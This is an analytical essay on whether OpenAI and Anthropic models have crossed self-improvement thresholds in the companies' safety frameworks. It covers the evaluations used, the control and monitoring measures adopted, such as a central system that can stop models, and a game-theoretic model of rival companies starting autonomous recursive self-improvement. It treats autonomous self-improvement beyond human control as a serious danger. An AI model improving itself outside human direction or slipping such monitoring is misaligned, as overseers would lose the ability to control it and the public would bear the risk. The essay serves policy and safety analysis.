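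Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model would reach the High threshold for self-improvement if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It would reach the Critical threshold if it could fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either an AI agent that surpassed human research scientists or several months in which each generation's worth of model improvement took a fifth of the time it did in 2024.

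On 17 November 2026, OpenAI published its safety documentation for GPT-6.2, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The passages that Mowshowitz quotes from it confirm press reports about the model's rating. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High threshold for self-improvement, but that the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol had not. In its July documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI had reported that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached that threshold. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first such model it has released externally, so an unreleased model may have reached the threshold earlier.

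OpenAI used five tests:

- finding out why a real OpenAI research experiment failed, from its code and logs
- writing a small program that performs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip
- reducing the time it takes to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy
- improving an already trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget
- building models for machine-learning competitions

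In all of these tests, people have already chosen the problem and how to score the result. The tests therefore support the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra is an excellent research assistant, which is what High means, but they provide little evidence about whether it could decide what to research. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are good enough if OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model, and he credits the company for admitting the result.

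OpenAI's response also shows that reaching High requires more precautions but doesn't require the company to stop. Before using the model more widely inside the company, OpenAI assessed its behaviour, isolated research environments better and built a central system called Control Room. That system monitors the models and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI then released the model. Mowshowitz doubts that the precautions would be enough "if it mattered most".

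OpenAI also made a broader commitment in its September blog post, writing that fully autonomous RSI is not happening today and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". The company said any decision to go ahead should depend on people's ability to keep control and on informed democratic choices. OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since such a researcher could work under human direction. But building it would remove the main technical obstacle to working without that direction, leaving only the company's own policy to prevent it.

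### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic meets it when two conditions hold:

1. The company observes or expects overall progress in capabilities that is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
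2. The faster pace is plausibly due to AI automating the research and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR had just reported that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI.

The policy's wording supports arguments on both sides. METR compared Anthropic's pace over the past year with its pace before that, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If the company's models used to gain 10 points a year on average but 12 a year during their best stretch, a present rate of 19 points would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the best. But the first condition also covers progress that Anthropic *expects*, so a doubling could count before the company observed it. The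 second condition requires only that AI is a plausible cause, which is easier to show than that it is the actual one.

The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is also in doubt. Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch AI's index, but in November its Fable 5.2 scored about level with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz therefore sees some chance that Anthropic's change of pace came from catching up and from a shift in focus. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes OpenAI's own acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation, according to Exame. His explanation doesn't settle what caused the acceleration at Anthropic, where METR ruled out faster growth in training compute.

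Cotra's reading seems more natural, because Anthropic could hardly say that it might meet the threshold "imminently" unless it was already close to expecting a doubling. But the published figures are too uncertain to prove her right, and Anthropic withheld the evidence that would help most. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for applying the policy, has promised a report on how well the company is meeting it, which would mean the company was judging its own compliance.

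The danger is about the same whether the true figure is 1.8 or 2.1, but the difference matters because a threshold is meant to settle in advance what a company would otherwise argue about under pressure. The two companies have also set very different thresholds. Anthropic would count a sustained doubling as dramatic, but it would fall far short of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's 2025 definition of Critical.

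### Two parties deciding whether to start

A company may regard autonomous recursive self-improvement as dangerous and still start it because it expects a rival to do so. People often describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides go ahead although both would be better off if neither did. Some participants disputed this description at the safety meeting that Conitzer attended in October 2026, so he worked out when it applies.

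In his game, two parties each choose whether to start. A party that starts gains a benefit of 1, but every start causes expected damage of *r* to each party. If the damage adds up, starting changes a party's payoff by 1 − *r* whatever its rival does, so starting is worthwhile if *r* is less than 1. But if both start, each ends up with 1 − 2*r*, which is worse than the 0 each would get if neither started when *r* is more than one half. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when *r* is between one half and 1.

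Conitzer also considers the opposite assumption, that the damage doesn't add up. Perhaps autonomous self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. In that case, starting it a second time adds no further danger. The table gives one party's payoff for some of his examples.

| What happens | *r* = 1/4, damage adds up | *r* = 3/4, damage adds up | *r* = 3/2, damage adds up | *r* = 3/2, damage doesn't add up |
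|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 | −1/2 |
| Only this party starts | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Only the rival starts | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, both parties start and both benefit. The second column is the prisoner's dilemma. In the third, a party that starts loses more than it gains, so neither has a reason to start.

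The last column is different because the best choice depends on what the rival does. If the rival holds back, this party should too, since 0 is better than −1/2. If the rival starts, this party should also start, since the danger exists either way and starting at least brings the benefit. Conitzer compares this with two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable, where one gains nothing by going without candles if the other has already lit some.

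Both neighbours could leave their candles unlit, but Conitzer suggests that habit might explain why they light them. Perhaps they have always lit small, harmless candles, and one day the shops sell only large ones. AI companies have similarly got used to everyone pressing ahead with weaker systems, so they expect everyone to press ahead with this one too.

The more dangerous a party thinks the process is, the less it has to trust its rival for holding back to be the better choice. Suppose it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*. Starting gives it 1 − *r* for certain, while holding back gives it −*r*(1 − *p*) on average, so holding back is better when *p* is more than 1/*r*. That threshold is about 67% when *r* is 3/2 and 10% when *r* is 10.

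Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two assumptions. For example, the first party to start might cause damage of 3, and the second might add 0.6. Nobody would then want to go first, but a party whose rival had already started would gain 1 by starting too and lose only another 0.6.

The game is a simplification. Companies don't face a single choice at a single moment, and an attempt to start might fail. Conitzer points out that people could make the choice more definite by setting a clear red line, which is one reason vague thresholds are a problem.

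### What might get both parties to hold back?

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", ETV Bharat reports. His own company's models were then improving about twice as fast as before. He may have been sincere despite this, because in both the prisoner's dilemma and the flammable house, a party that would prefer everyone to stop still does better by continuing while its rival continues. A stronger test of sincerity is whether a company lets outsiders check on it.

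Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would take part. Evaluators don't slow companies down themselves, but they could provide the good evidence each company needs that its rivals are holding back. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which reveal less about whether a company is automating its research. METR's study of Anthropic did measure the pace, but its redactions would have left many of a suspicious rival's doubts unresolved.

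Trust alone does not solve a prisoner's dilemma, because each party gains by going ahead even if it is sure the other will hold back. When *r* is three-quarters, that gain is a quarter, so a penalty larger than a quarter would remove the temptation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September, has no such penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. It could still help in the flammable house, where a public promise might be enough to change what each party expects the other to do. But the accord relies mainly on self-regulation, and all six companies are American, so it gives them little reason to expect restraint from a rival in China.

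Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, argued that AI development should move only as fast as confidence in safety allowed, with coordinated slowdowns when necessary. Kumari, in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, reported that he also thought the companies' voluntary policies might have to become mandatory standards, with outside auditors, governments or international bodies involved.

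On 22 November, Pachocki made a more specific proposal, that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that pretraining reduces. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new capabilities might appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 means the model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about one half, compared with 0.40 for GPT-4.

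A number like this would provide the sharp line that Conitzer's game assumes, and companies already measure it. But Exame notes that each company uses different data, so the figures aren't directly comparable. It adds that later stages of training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured before them. A company could also stay within the limit while its agents improved their scaffolds. Pachocki accepts that developers would also need other measures. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he has not proposed a starting value or a date, Altman endorsed the idea, and Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI.

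Those who reject a slowdown may think that *r* is small. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, gives some grounds for this in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). He says that developers have used models to help build the next ones for years, and that attempts to have AI train AI have brought minor improvements rather than big creative leaps. Thickstun doesn't argue against a slowdown there, but someone who expects only minor gains to continue would have little reason to want one. If *r* were a quarter, each party to an agreement to hold back would give up half a unit of benefit, which might include new medicines as well as profits.

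In the same article, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, calls fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He thinks companies are now much closer to the bigger leaps. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September because he thought both companies were "gambling with our lives". A party that agreed with Aguirre or Coxon would estimate *r* to be far above 1 and would hold back alone if the damage added up. But it could not protect itself from a rival that estimated *r* to be a quarter and started anyway.

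Another argument against a slowdown is that someone else will go ahead regardless. In Conitzer's game, this is a reason to join in if the rival really will start and a second start adds little danger, but not a reason to start first or to refuse an agreement that both parties could verify.

The game also leaves out the public, since its only players are the two companies. Suppose each company expects to lose a quarter of a unit if things go wrong, while everyone else together would lose ten. By its own accounting, each company is right to start. More trust between them would change nothing, because neither wants to stop. Only people outside the companies would have a reason to stop them, and they would need some power to do it.
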